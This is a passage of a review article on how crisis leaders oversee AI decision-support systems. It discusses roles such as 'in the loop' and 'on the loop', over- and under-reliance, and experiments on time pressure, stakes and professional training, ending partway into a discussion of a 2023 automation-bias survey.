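# Human oversight of AI decision support in crisis leadership: defining roles and designing with the people who use it

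## What does AI do for a crisis leader, and what is human oversight supposed to add?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring its output and correcting, overriding or stopping the system when it is wrong. It has become important in crisis leadership because disaster agencies and health departments increasingly use AI to sort through more information than their staff could read. In the usual arrangement, called AI decision support, the system gathers information, summarises it, makes predictions or recommends actions, and a person makes the decision. That person is the crisis leader, who has the authority to decide for an organisation or a public during a serious threat, under uncertainty and with little time. A particular decision may also have a decision owner, the named person who makes it and answers for it, who need not be the leader at the top. The arrangement depends on someone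 noticing a wrong output while there is still time to act.

### What a crisis demands of its leaders

Crisis scholars mostly agree on what a crisis is. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) defines it as a serious threat to the basic structures or values of a community or organisation, which forces vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. Climate change and future pension deficits are threats, but they rarely feel like crises because most politicians don't see them as urgent. The uncertainty is about causes, consequences and remedies. Remedies are uncertain because nobody can say what effects an option will have or how others will react to it. People also disagree about whether a crisis exists at all, and some have reasons to talk it up or play it down.

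Boin and colleagues also set out what leaders have to do in a crisis. They must detect the threat, often from vague and contradictory signals, and then make sense of it by deciding which reports to believe, how bad things are, and where they are heading. They make hard choices about scarce resources and conflicting values, and they coordinate organisations that may never have worked together and do not all answer to the same boss. They explain events to the public ("meaning making") while rivals offer other explanations. Afterwards they account for what they did, and they are supposed to learn from it, which Boin and colleagues consider one of the least developed parts of crisis management. An AI error made early in this sequence can affect the later tasks. If a governor repeats a model's casualty forecast on television, it becomes part of the public explanation, and the governor will have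 to defend it at the inquiry.

The person who does all this is often not an expert in the threat. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, note that in a large American health emergency, decisions normally made by specialists tend to move up to elected officials, partly because only officials such as governors have the necessary legal powers. Few of them have training in public health. Other decisions should be made at lower levels. D’Alessio, Quaglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Leading through Crisis*, concluded from their review that centralised decision-making often delays crucial interventions, and that responders in the field need delegated authority.

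### Four functions a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way to describe what automation does in such a setting. It divides the work into four classes of function, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.

- **Information acquisition.** After an earthquake, drones and satellites collect images of the affected area, or software gathers social media posts from people on the spot.
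- **Information analysis.** A model marks the collapsed buildings in those images, or forecasts next week's hospital admissions from this week's cases.
- **Decision and action selection.** A drought forecast crosses a threshold that officials agreed beforehand, and the system selects the districts that should receive aid early.
- **Action implementation.** An earthquake warning system sends out its alerts automatically, because only seconds separate detection from the shaking.

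One system may combine all four at different levels. A flood service might collect its data automatically, analyse it with a model, propose an evacuation zone, and leave the order itself to a mayor. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing it, and can create new demands for coordination. The mayor no longer reads river gauges but now has to judge a model's analysis of them, which takes a different skill.

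Oversight is needed for information synthesis as well as for the third function, recommendation. Synthesis organises the facts of a case without telling the leader what to do, but it can still largely determine the decision. Suppose an AI system condenses four hundred emergency calls during a flood into one page and omits three calls from a care home whose ground floor is under water. The leader then sends the boats to the places on the page and misses the care home, although nobody recommended abandoning it.

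Boin and colleagues retell a real case with the same structure, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as analysed by the sociologist Charles Perrow. The operators misread a warning signal and applied the correct response to the problem they thought they had, which made the actual problem worse. Mystified when it persisted, they applied the same response again. The case shows that people can fail because their picture of the situation is wrong, even when they respond competently to that picture. The control room had no AI, so the case is not evidence of how often a machine's summary misleads.

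A summary may even be harder to oversee than a recommendation. A leader who is told to evacuate the eastern district can ask why, but nothing in a summary shows what it left out. The leader can find an omission only by going back to the calls, which is the work the system was meant to save. The people who chose the data sources and thresholds, possibly years earlier, also now hold some of the power over the decision.

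### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three common phrases describe a person's role in relation to an AI system. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) documents a 2025 seminar on human oversight at which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained two of them. A human in the loop approves the system's output, while a human on the loop monitors the process and can intervene. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes an older scale of automation by Endsley and Kiris (1995) that makes nearly the same distinction. At one level the system's decision needs the human's agreement, and at the next the system decides and acts while the human can only veto.

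The two roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the person is busy on another call, an alert that needs approval from someone in the loop waits while the water rises, whereas an alert supervised by someone on the loop goes out even if it is wrong. The seminar's working group on autonomous driving discussed a remote overseer responsible for a whole fleet of vehicles. Critical situations are referred to this person, but time-critical decisions are made in the vehicles. The group expected such an overseer to struggle to understand a situation from a distance, with limited information and a fluctuating workload.

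"Human in command" is the loosest of the phrases. It usually means that someone has authority over the whole system and decides whether to use it, for which decisions, and when to switch it off. A leader can be in command of a system that runs with nobody in the loop, for example by deciding in advance that alerts above a certain magnitude need no approval.

These labels fit a single function better than a whole system. In most AI decision support, a person is in the loop for the final choice, because nothing happens until the leader signs. But while the AI gathers and summarises the information for that choice, the same leader may be on the loop at best, and often can't see the process at all. A human can therefore make the decision without any human having checked the facts.

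### Four ways for a check to end

The AI output is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts it or rejects it.

| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance: the error goes through |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance: good advice is lost | Appropriate rejection: oversight catches the error |

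Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They listed the operator's workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the influences on monitoring.

These outcomes are distinct from the habits of mind that produce them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without adequate checking, either by following its output or by missing what it did not flag. It most often leads to over-reliance. The missed care home is one form of this, but it fits the table poorly because there was no explicit statement to accept or reject. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement, and it leads to under-reliance.

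Anchoring, which means staying too close to the first judgement or figure one met, can produce either error. Take a planner who estimates that 2,000 people need shelter and then sees a model's figure of 6,000. Researchers measure the response as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the planner settles on 3,000, the weight is 1,000 ÷ 4,000, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the planner ignored the model, and 1 means the planner adopted its figure. Whether 0.25 is too little depends on how many people turn up. If the true number is 6,000, the planner anchored on a poor first guess. If the planner had seen the model's figure first and it was wrong, the same anchoring would have kept the planner close to 6,000.

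The table also makes it possible to say when oversight improves matters. Imagine (the numbers are invented) a system that gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. Without any overseer, 90 decisions come out right. Now add a person who catches five of the ten errors and puts each right, but who also rejects nine of the 90 good recommendations and replaces them with something worse. That leaves 81 + 5 = 86 right decisions, fewer than before. In general, if the system is right with probability *p*, and the person rejects wrong outputs at rate *c* and right ones at rate *f*, the number of right decisions goes up only if

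*c*(1 − *p*) > *f p*

on the simplifying assumption that whoever rejects an error then decides correctly, and whoever rejects good advice does not. With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, the person must wrongly reject fewer than one good output in 18. If the system is right 99 times in 100, the limit falls to about one in 198. So a better machine leaves its overseer less room for mistakes of their own.

This sum has two limitations. It counts all errors as equal, although stopping one catastrophic order may justify many needless delays. It also gives a good score to a person who approves everything unread, as long as the machine is right. In a crisis, people do not know at the time which column of the table they are in, and sometimes they never find out, since nobody can observe the epidemic that a lockdown prevented. *Decision‐Making in Public Health Crises* (Al qaf'an, Alford and colleagues, 2026),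 a review of 21 studies, includes an analysis of the first regional shelter-in-place orders in California's Bay Area, which argues for judging such decisions by the quality of the process at the time. Oversight should be judged the same way, by whether the person was in a position to catch an error if there had been one.

### What an overseer needs, and what a crisis takes away

Langer and colleagues give the fullest account of that position. Their seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, brought together psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. They define oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to reduce risk sufficiently. They argue that oversight works when the person doing it has four things: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions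 are the group's considered view, and no experiment has established that they are the right ones, but they can be used to examine what goes wrong when oversight fails.

Epistemic access means being able to know what one needs to know about the system and the situation. Campbell and colleagues write that health emergencies typically begin with a severe shortage of information, while many people demand action anyway. AI systems lack this information too. Even a forecasting model trained thoroughly on past influenza seasons may do badly in a new pandemic, they note, because the virus spreads differently and people behave differently. A leader who wants to check the forecast then has little independent evidence, because official data are late, eyewitness reports are unverified, and the model may already have used both.

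Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, not just permission to press a stop button. Al qaf'an and colleagues include a study of commanders in a terrorist attack with mass casualties, in which most of the critical decisions fell within the first 30 minutes. The study relied on recollection and on radio logs that miss informal talk, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. Still, an overseer who needed an hour to look into a doubtful output would have been too late to influence most of those decisions. Many crisis measures are also hard to undo. For example, withdrawing an evacuation order does not clear the traffic jam it has caused.

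The people who understand a model's weaknesses often lack the authority to act on them. For example, a governor deciding whether to close schools may not know about weaknesses that the analyst understands. Langer and colleagues allow for oversight shared among several people, but sharing it helps only if the person with authority hears about any doubts before deciding.

Self-control is the newest item on the list. An earlier version, which Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz presented at the same seminar, had only the other three. The seminar report does not explain the addition in detail, but it plausibly means that overseers must be able to control their attention and act on their own judgement. Crises weaken that ability. Boin and colleagues warn that stress can severely impair how people handle information, and many decisions come close together in the early phase. Long crises weaken it more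 slowly. In one study of primary-care managers during COVID-19 that Al qaf'an and colleagues summarise, the managers felt lonely in their decisions and stretched to their limits. An overseer in that state may notice that an output looks odd and still not challenge it.

Finally, having fitting intentions means that the person is mainly trying to reduce the risk, rather than to clear a queue or stay out of trouble. Boin and colleagues describe how inquiries can turn into "blame games" in which leaders must prove that they were not at fault. A leader who expects one has a motive to follow the AI's recommendation in order to cite it in their defense later. Leaders can also have a motive to avoid following it. Campbell and colleagues suspect that, without an agreed framework for governing AI, elected officials may hesitate to back AI-derived recommendations when the public is watching closely.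 In both cases, the leader puts managing the inquiry ahead of judging whether the output is correct.

### Why findings from calmer settings may not carry over

Research on people and automation developed around the control of underwater vessels and air traffic. Much of it assumes, often implicitly, that one operator works with one machine on a predefined task. Those assumptions fail in a crisis, when police, hospitals, volunteers, businesses and ministers all act at once and their roles shift as they improvise. An AI output may reach six of them in different versions. It is then hard to identify "the human" who is supposed to catch an error, and each can reasonably suppose that another has checked.

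In ordinary planning, people take longer over more far-reaching decisions, and a city may debate a new district for years. In a crisis, leaders have to make far-reaching decisions quickly. Governments imposed lockdowns and travel bans within days, with little understanding of the effects on schooling and income, and waiting for better information would also have had consequences. This weakens the case for the common advice to designers of AI systems that actions should be small and reversible so that a person can correct them later.

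The standard of a good decision can also change. Relief organisations commit themselves to humanity, neutrality, impartiality and independence, but nobody has yet put these principles into a form an algorithm can apply. A system may accurately rank districts by expected lives saved per truckload and still violate impartiality because remote villages always come last. An overseer who checks only for factual errors would miss this. Goals may also conflict in ways no one has settled beforehand, as when governments weighed increased surveillance against public health during the COVID-19 pandemic.

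How far this limits the use of other research is debatable. The human-factors specialists at Dagstuhl called the problems of oversight "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and they have a strong case on attention and workload, because fatigue affects a controller and an incident commander in much the same way. Boin and colleagues also distinguish unique events from variations on a theme, such as hurricanes and floods, for which agencies can write specific plans. Results from an aviation simulator probably transfer better to a flood control room in its tenth flood season than to a cabinet in the first week of an unknown disease.

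There is little direct evidence on how a cabinet makes decisions in an emergency, even without AI. D'Alessio and colleagues screened 4,073 articles for studies of how institutional decision-makers decide in emergencies and found nine. The 21 studies that Al qaf'an and colleagues found come mostly from COVID-19 and from richer countries. We therefore have to infer how leaders oversee AI in a crisis from experiments on other people doing other tasks, starting with those conducted under time pressure.

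## How does time pressure change what people do with a machine's advice?

Because researchers cannot assign some leaders to a fast crisis and others to a slow one, they give people a small task with a time limit and a machine's advice, and measure how much the advice changes their answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience.

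The experts looked at images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. This task is routine but hard to do by eye, and laboratories rely on the estimate to judge whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI system's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and wrong to varying degrees on the rest.

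With the countdown, the experts moved their final answers an average of 0.54 of the way from their earlier estimate to the AI's figure, compared with 0.48 without it. If the countdown made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about two out of a hundred such experiments.

### What a weight of 0.54 means

These figures are a form of the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two. Suppose a planner first thinks that 2,000 people must leave a valley below a damaged dam. A model then estimates 5,000, and the planner settles on 3,500. The weight is (3,500 − 2,000) ÷ (5,000 − 2,000), or 0.5. At the pathologists' unhurried weight of 0.48, the planner would have settled on 3,440, and at their hurried weight of 0.54, on 3,620. The countdown would therefore have added 180 people, or a few busloads,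 to the plan.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this formula that stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance a person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still remaining to the advice. The two versions agree when the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, but differ when someone moves away from the advice. If the planner distrusts the model and lowers the estimate from 2,000 to 1,000, the plain weight is −0.33 but the variant gives 0.2, as if the planner had moved partway toward the advice. The researchers also checked the result with a regression that predicts the final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the AI's share rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

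Part of this rise may come from less consistent first estimates rather than greater reliance on the AI. Experts give somewhat different answers to the same image two weeks apart, and their unaided estimates were worse under the countdown (off by 15.3 percentage points on average, against 13.6 without it). If hurried first estimates are also more erratic, they will predict the later ones less well, and the regression will shift some of their weight to the AI's advice even if nobody relied on it more. The experiment had no group that repeated the images without AI, which would have settled this. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same shift in the same task, from 0.49 to 0.55 over 560 estimates, but it appears to use the same data, so it doesn't count as a replication.

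To see how much harm the extra weight did, the researchers looked at a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Nineteen of these cases happened with the countdown and 19 without, so haste did not make them more common. The hurried estimates ended further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average against 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be chance.

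The AI also cut the average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. People who rely more on a useful tool when they have less time to think may be behaving sensibly. A higher weight of advice is a failure of oversight only when the machine is wrong and the person could have noticed.

### Does haste favour the machine, or whatever came first?

Earlier experiments suggest that the effect of time pressure on how people use a machine's advice depends on whether they see the advice before or after forming their own view.

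In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether students would pass a course, using facts such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. Participants practised on 15 cases with the correct answers and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 new cases, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and saw the AI's prediction from the start. In eight of these cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases where a trained participant should be able to notice the error.

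Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers attribute the increase to anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and need time to adjust away from it. The evidence for a trend is positive but not strong, because the confidence interval for the effect of each extra second runs from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

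In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants made a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion, then decided whether to change their minds. They generally kept their first answer, but having more time for the final decision made them more likely to follow the AI. The effect of cutting the time before the first judgement varied by task.

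So extra time moved people away from the machine's advice in one experiment and towards it in the other. Both results make sense if people in a hurry keep whichever judgement came first and need time to reconsider it, whether it was the AI's or their own. This might also explain the pathologists' behaviour, though the fit is weaker. They had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's figure beside the image, so the AI's figure was probably the first one they had in mind in that session.

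If this reading is right, over-reliance under time pressure should rise when the advice comes first and fall when the person's own judgement comes first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this, because it used both orders with and without time pressure. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its answer was not the best.

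In the second and larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with one that suggested 60 seconds per alien. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, with half a point for an acceptable medicine.

| | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per case, no timer → timer | Over-reliance, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| **Advice first** | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
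| **Own judgement first** | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

As predicted, time pressure clearly increased over-reliance when the advice came first, from 0.41 to 0.59. When people judged for themselves first, over-reliance rose from 0.36 to 0.44 instead of falling, as predicted. That rise was small and may be noise, but there is no sign that hurried people stuck to their own answers.

Swaroop and colleagues suspect that the result depends on which phase of the decision feels rushed, since their timer put pressure on both. A person who has had to guess has little reason to keep their own answer when the advice arrives. Their measure may also contribute to the result, because it counts every match with a poor recommendation, even when a hurried participant had already picked the same inferior medicine unaided.

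Perhaps people in a hurry simply finish in whatever way takes the least effort. That would mean accepting advice that is already on the screen, but usually keeping an answer they have already worked out, unless it is so rough that using the machine's saves worry. This account explains everything the "first judgement" reading does, as well as the row of the table that reading doesn't explain. It is also looser, and so harder to refute. An experiment could separate the two by letting people form a firm view of their own and then making the AI's answer the default, so that keeping their own view takes extra effort. None of the experiments here did that.

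The table also shows that, under the timer, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per case and those who judged first took 55, with about the same accuracy. Without any AI, accuracy fell to 0.51. Over-reliance rose sharply in the advice-first group, but accuracy hardly suffered because the AI's recommendation was less than optimal in only 40% of cases, and half of those recommendations were still acceptable medicines. Saving the same 14 seconds would be much less worthwhile with a system whose rare errors are catastrophic.

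The smaller experiment gave a less clear result. Each of its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and over-reliance on advice shown first was only slightly higher with the timer (0.56 against 0.51), a difference within the range of chance. This seems to be because people who had worked against the clock kept hurrying after it was removed. If the same happens in emergencies, control room staff may still check advice as quickly on the third day as they did on the first night, even though they have more time.

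Averages also hide large differences between people. In both experiments, most people who over-relied in the first half of the session did so again in the second. Personality questionnaires were little help in identifying them beforehand.

### What later studies add

Later work has moved towards longer and less artificial tasks. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers used screen recordings to estimate how many steps the work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of those steps the tools had saved. The fraction was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four. Developers with one hour also reused more of the AI's output directly, with less back-and-forth.

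This result extends the effect from seconds to hours, and to situations where the person decides what to ask. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment was designed to validate the new measure, and the researchers chose time pressure because they already believed it increased reliance. Simpler measures, such as the share of AI-written code in the final product, did not differ significantly between the groups.

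The wider literature is more mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced that dependence, and they conclude that the effect may vary with the task. The difference between the two orders still matters for crisis leaders, because they will usually see the advice before forming their own judgement. A briefing that opens with the model's casualty forecast anchors everyone in the room before they have made their own estimates. Whether changing the order is a good remedy is a separate question that belongs with the other ways of helping people catch errors.

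### High stakes do not reliably make people more careful

Mistakes also have worse consequences in a crisis, which might offset the haste by making people check the advice more carefully. Two recent sets of experiments tested this, and their results seem to conflict.

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people recruited online to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was right on 28 of them. For some participants, the disease was mild and the bonus for accuracy was £1.50. For the others, it was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50, and they had to be more accurate to keep it. The second group took longer over each AI-assisted diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

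The bonus rules cannot explain this. In the high-stakes group, the bonus shrank below 90% accuracy and reached zero at 75%, so anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 70% and lost the whole bonus. Johnson suggests that participants found their own judgements hard to verify and deferred to the AI under pressure, possibly to share the responsibility.

In this experiment, participants with little at stake were more likely to stick to a correct first diagnosis that the AI contradicted if they took longer to decide. Their odds of doing so roughly tripled for each standard step in decision time. In the high-stakes group, the model multiplies that factor by about a third, which brings it back to about one, meaning no association with decision time. Johnson describes this as growing deference to wrong advice with longer deliberation. On the usual reading of such a model, the coefficients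 show only that extra thinking time stopped helping. That still gives reason to doubt that a few more minutes will protect a frightened decision-maker. However, people chose their own pace and may have spent longer on the pictures that confused them most.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that stakes helped. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their AI system almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

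The main finding is that people who could consult the AI declined to answer less often. In the first experiment, they declined 6% of the time, against 36% for people without AI. The pattern held in every later experiment, including one in which the AI's answer appeared automatically. With nothing at stake, participants with AI access answered correctly 9% of the time, against 28% for those without, so some of them must have given up answers they would have got right. In the experiment that asked about confidence, participants with AI access rated theirs at 76 out of 100, against 30 for those without.

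Three of the experiments added a ten-cent payment for a correct answer and a ten-cent penalty for a wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. Participants who could choose whether to ask the AI for help then did so slightly less often, and those with AI access gave more correct answers. In the experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically, for example, correct answers rose from 7% to 14%.

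So higher stakes increased over-reliance in one case and reduced it in the other. The tasks differ in ways that could account for this:

- **The quality of the advice.** Johnson's AI was right 70% of the time, so leaning on it often paid off. The film AI was nearly always wrong, so almost any independence looked like an improvement.
- **A way out.** Johnson's participants had to choose between two diagnoses. The film participants could decline at no cost, and in two of the three experiments with stakes, those with AI access did so more often when money was involved.
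- **Something to check against.** A person may remember a film, or look it up. (Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did.) A person unsure about an invented disease had only the tutorial and their own eyes.

Being able to choose whether to see the advice probably doesn't explain the difference, since stakes also improved accuracy when the AI's answer appeared automatically. Sample size should also matter, since about 2,500 people took part in the film experiments with stakes and 52 in Johnson's. Most plausibly, stakes make people try harder, but this helps only when they have a way to check or permission to say they are unsure. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has varied these conditions side by side.

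In both studies, people still relied too much on the AI when something was at stake. With money at risk and the AI's answer on the screen, participants in the film study were still right only 14% of the time, against 27% for those who had no AI. Neither study tested time pressure, but Marcoccia and colleagues report that Shaw and Nave (2026) tried both incentives and time pressure in experiments with an erring AI. Neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern of lower accuracy and higher confidence.

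When people stop saying "I don't know", it may matter more in a crisis than in a quiz. If a duty officer says that nobody knows how many people are still in the hospital basement, someone goes to look. If a system gives a figure of 12, the officer may pass it on, and nobody goes to look. The film experiments cannot show how often this would happen with an AI that is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues name that as the main open question.

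### From a countdown to a queue

All of these participants worked alone at a screen, whereas people in a crisis team have colleagues who may catch an error or reinforce it. An experiment with trauma teams, described later in the discussion of participatory design, comes closer to that situation. Most of the tasks were games or puzzles, and the few professionals were pathologists and programmers doing familiar tasks. Several samples are small, and even Swaroop's 316 participants were split across eight groups.

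Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found much the same in a review of 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used novices. In twenty, people judged first and then saw the advice, while only four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from people who judged before seeing the advice, which a crisis leader is less likely to do.

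The timer on each image is also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel time pressure because of the number of samples waiting, so timing each image may not produce the same behaviour. Control rooms are similar, in that an overseer may have enough time for any one recommendation but not for all of them.

An invented example shows the consequence. An AI system in a flood control room issues 30 recommendations an hour, and a proper check takes six minutes. One overseer can check 10 an hour, which leaves 20 unchecked. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, two errors pass each hour without anyone having looked at them. In general, with *n* recommendations an hour, *t* minutes per check and an error rate of *e*, the number of unchecked errors per hour is

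*e* × (*n* − 60 ÷ *t*)

as long as the recommendations arrive faster than one person can check them. This assumes that the overseer picks which ones to check at random, works without a break, and catches every error in the ones checked. It includes no anchoring, fatigue or misplaced trust. A perfectly unbiased overseer would still let two errors through.

Working faster may not help. Suppose the overseer halves the check to three minutes and gets through 20 recommendations an hour. The 10 unchecked ones now contain one error instead of two. But the 20 checked ones contain two errors, and if the quicker check catches only half of them, one slips through. The total is still two missed errors an hour, although two thirds of the recommendations are now logged as checked instead of one third. A catch rate of about half is plausible, since people with the least time in Rastogi's experiment caught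 about half of the false predictions, though that experiment used student grades, which are very different from flood orders.

The overseer could also insist on checking every recommendation, but the backlog would then grow by 20 an hour. After three hours, 60 would be waiting. Those would take six hours to check, and the water would have moved by the time someone reached the last one.

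## Do trained professionals oversee AI better in a simulated or real emergency?

Most participants in the experiments on haste were amateurs at the task, and professionals, who train for years to avoid such mistakes, might do better. The most direct test of this comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft with the help of advice that was often wrong, and compared them with 702 young members of the public who had done the same task. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system less than half as often as the comparison group.

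Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They practised on five images, with feedback and no time limit, and then identified ten more with seven or ten seconds for each. After each answer, they usually saw a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

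The cadets took part in May 2025 through a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. The comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To make this group resemble the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice images identified correctly** | 77% | 52% |
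| **Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all counted trials** | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| **The same error, adjusted share of trials with wrong advice** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all counted trials** | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The third row is the fairest measure of over-reliance because it covers only trials where the advice was wrong, and over-reliance is only possible in those trials. It shows that the cadets' odds of following a wrong recommendation were about 60% lower than the public's, with a confidence interval from roughly 20% to 80% lower, in a regression that adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

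Kahn and colleagues had also considered the opposite prediction, that future officers would rely on AI too much. Fast battles put pressure on officers to delegate, and officers who know their own limits may overrate a machine that is supposed to be more accurate.

### Knowledge of AI or skill at the task?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in military technology, high-stakes decisions and AI probably helped them, though they say they cannot prove it. Knowledge of AI is the least convincing explanation. The cadets scored higher on an index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but a higher score did not predict fewer errors, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for the score.

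Trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice either, so the cadets' apparently healthy scepticism may not have helped them reject it. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and also more worried about its dangers. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

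Skill at identifying aircraft is a more plausible explanation. The public got 52% of the practice images right with no time limit, and guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. Many of them must have been close to guessing, which would make them more willing to take any advice. The regression controls for practice scores, but five images are only a crude measure of skill, so part of the apparent West Point effect may still be a difference in skill.

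Motivation could also matter, since cadets can expect to use such systems in combat, whereas the public were filling in a survey. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to military training. The two surveys were taken three years apart, and chatbots became widely known in between. All the cadets also attend one American academy.

If knowing about AI protected the cadets, a flood service could send its staff on a course about AI. But if their ability to recognise a tail protected them, the staff need to stay good at reading river gauges, a skill they are likely to lose once a model reads the gauges for them.

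### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The counts give reason to doubt two conclusions that Kahn and colleagues draw about the apparent severe under-reliance in the last row of the table. The first is that both groups were much more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The second is that whatever protected the cadets from accepting wrong advice did nothing to keep them from discounting right advice.

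Half of the advice conditions contained a correct recommendation, so the cadets should have received correct advice in roughly 260 of the 516 trials. If they rejected it in 229 of those, they rejected it almost nine times in ten. But the study counts advice as followed only if the person switches answers, so agreement would be counted as rejection. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice images correctly without help, so in most of these trials the advice probably agreed with the answer they had already given.

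Kahn and colleagues describe selecting only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, which should have prevented this. However, 516 is about the number of easier trials in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524), and only about half of those would have involved a contradiction. The 44% therefore probably includes trials in which cadets agreed with the advice as well as trials in which they rejected it, so the true rate of under-reliance is unknown. The figures for wrong advice do not have this problem, because switching from a right answer to a wrong one is clearly an error.

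Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, which suggests that any reluctance was not specific to machines. (The paper's tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but cadets switch less than the public in both.) Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

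The cadets paid more attention to what they had heard about testing. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying on the description is sensible if it is honest, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were right about half the time, so the description was no guide to accuracy. An emergency service that relied on such descriptions could be misled by a supplier who exaggerated how well it had tested a product.

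### A little knowledge of AI

The comparison group came from an earlier survey by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn (2023). In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they expected people with no knowledge of AI to distrust it, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

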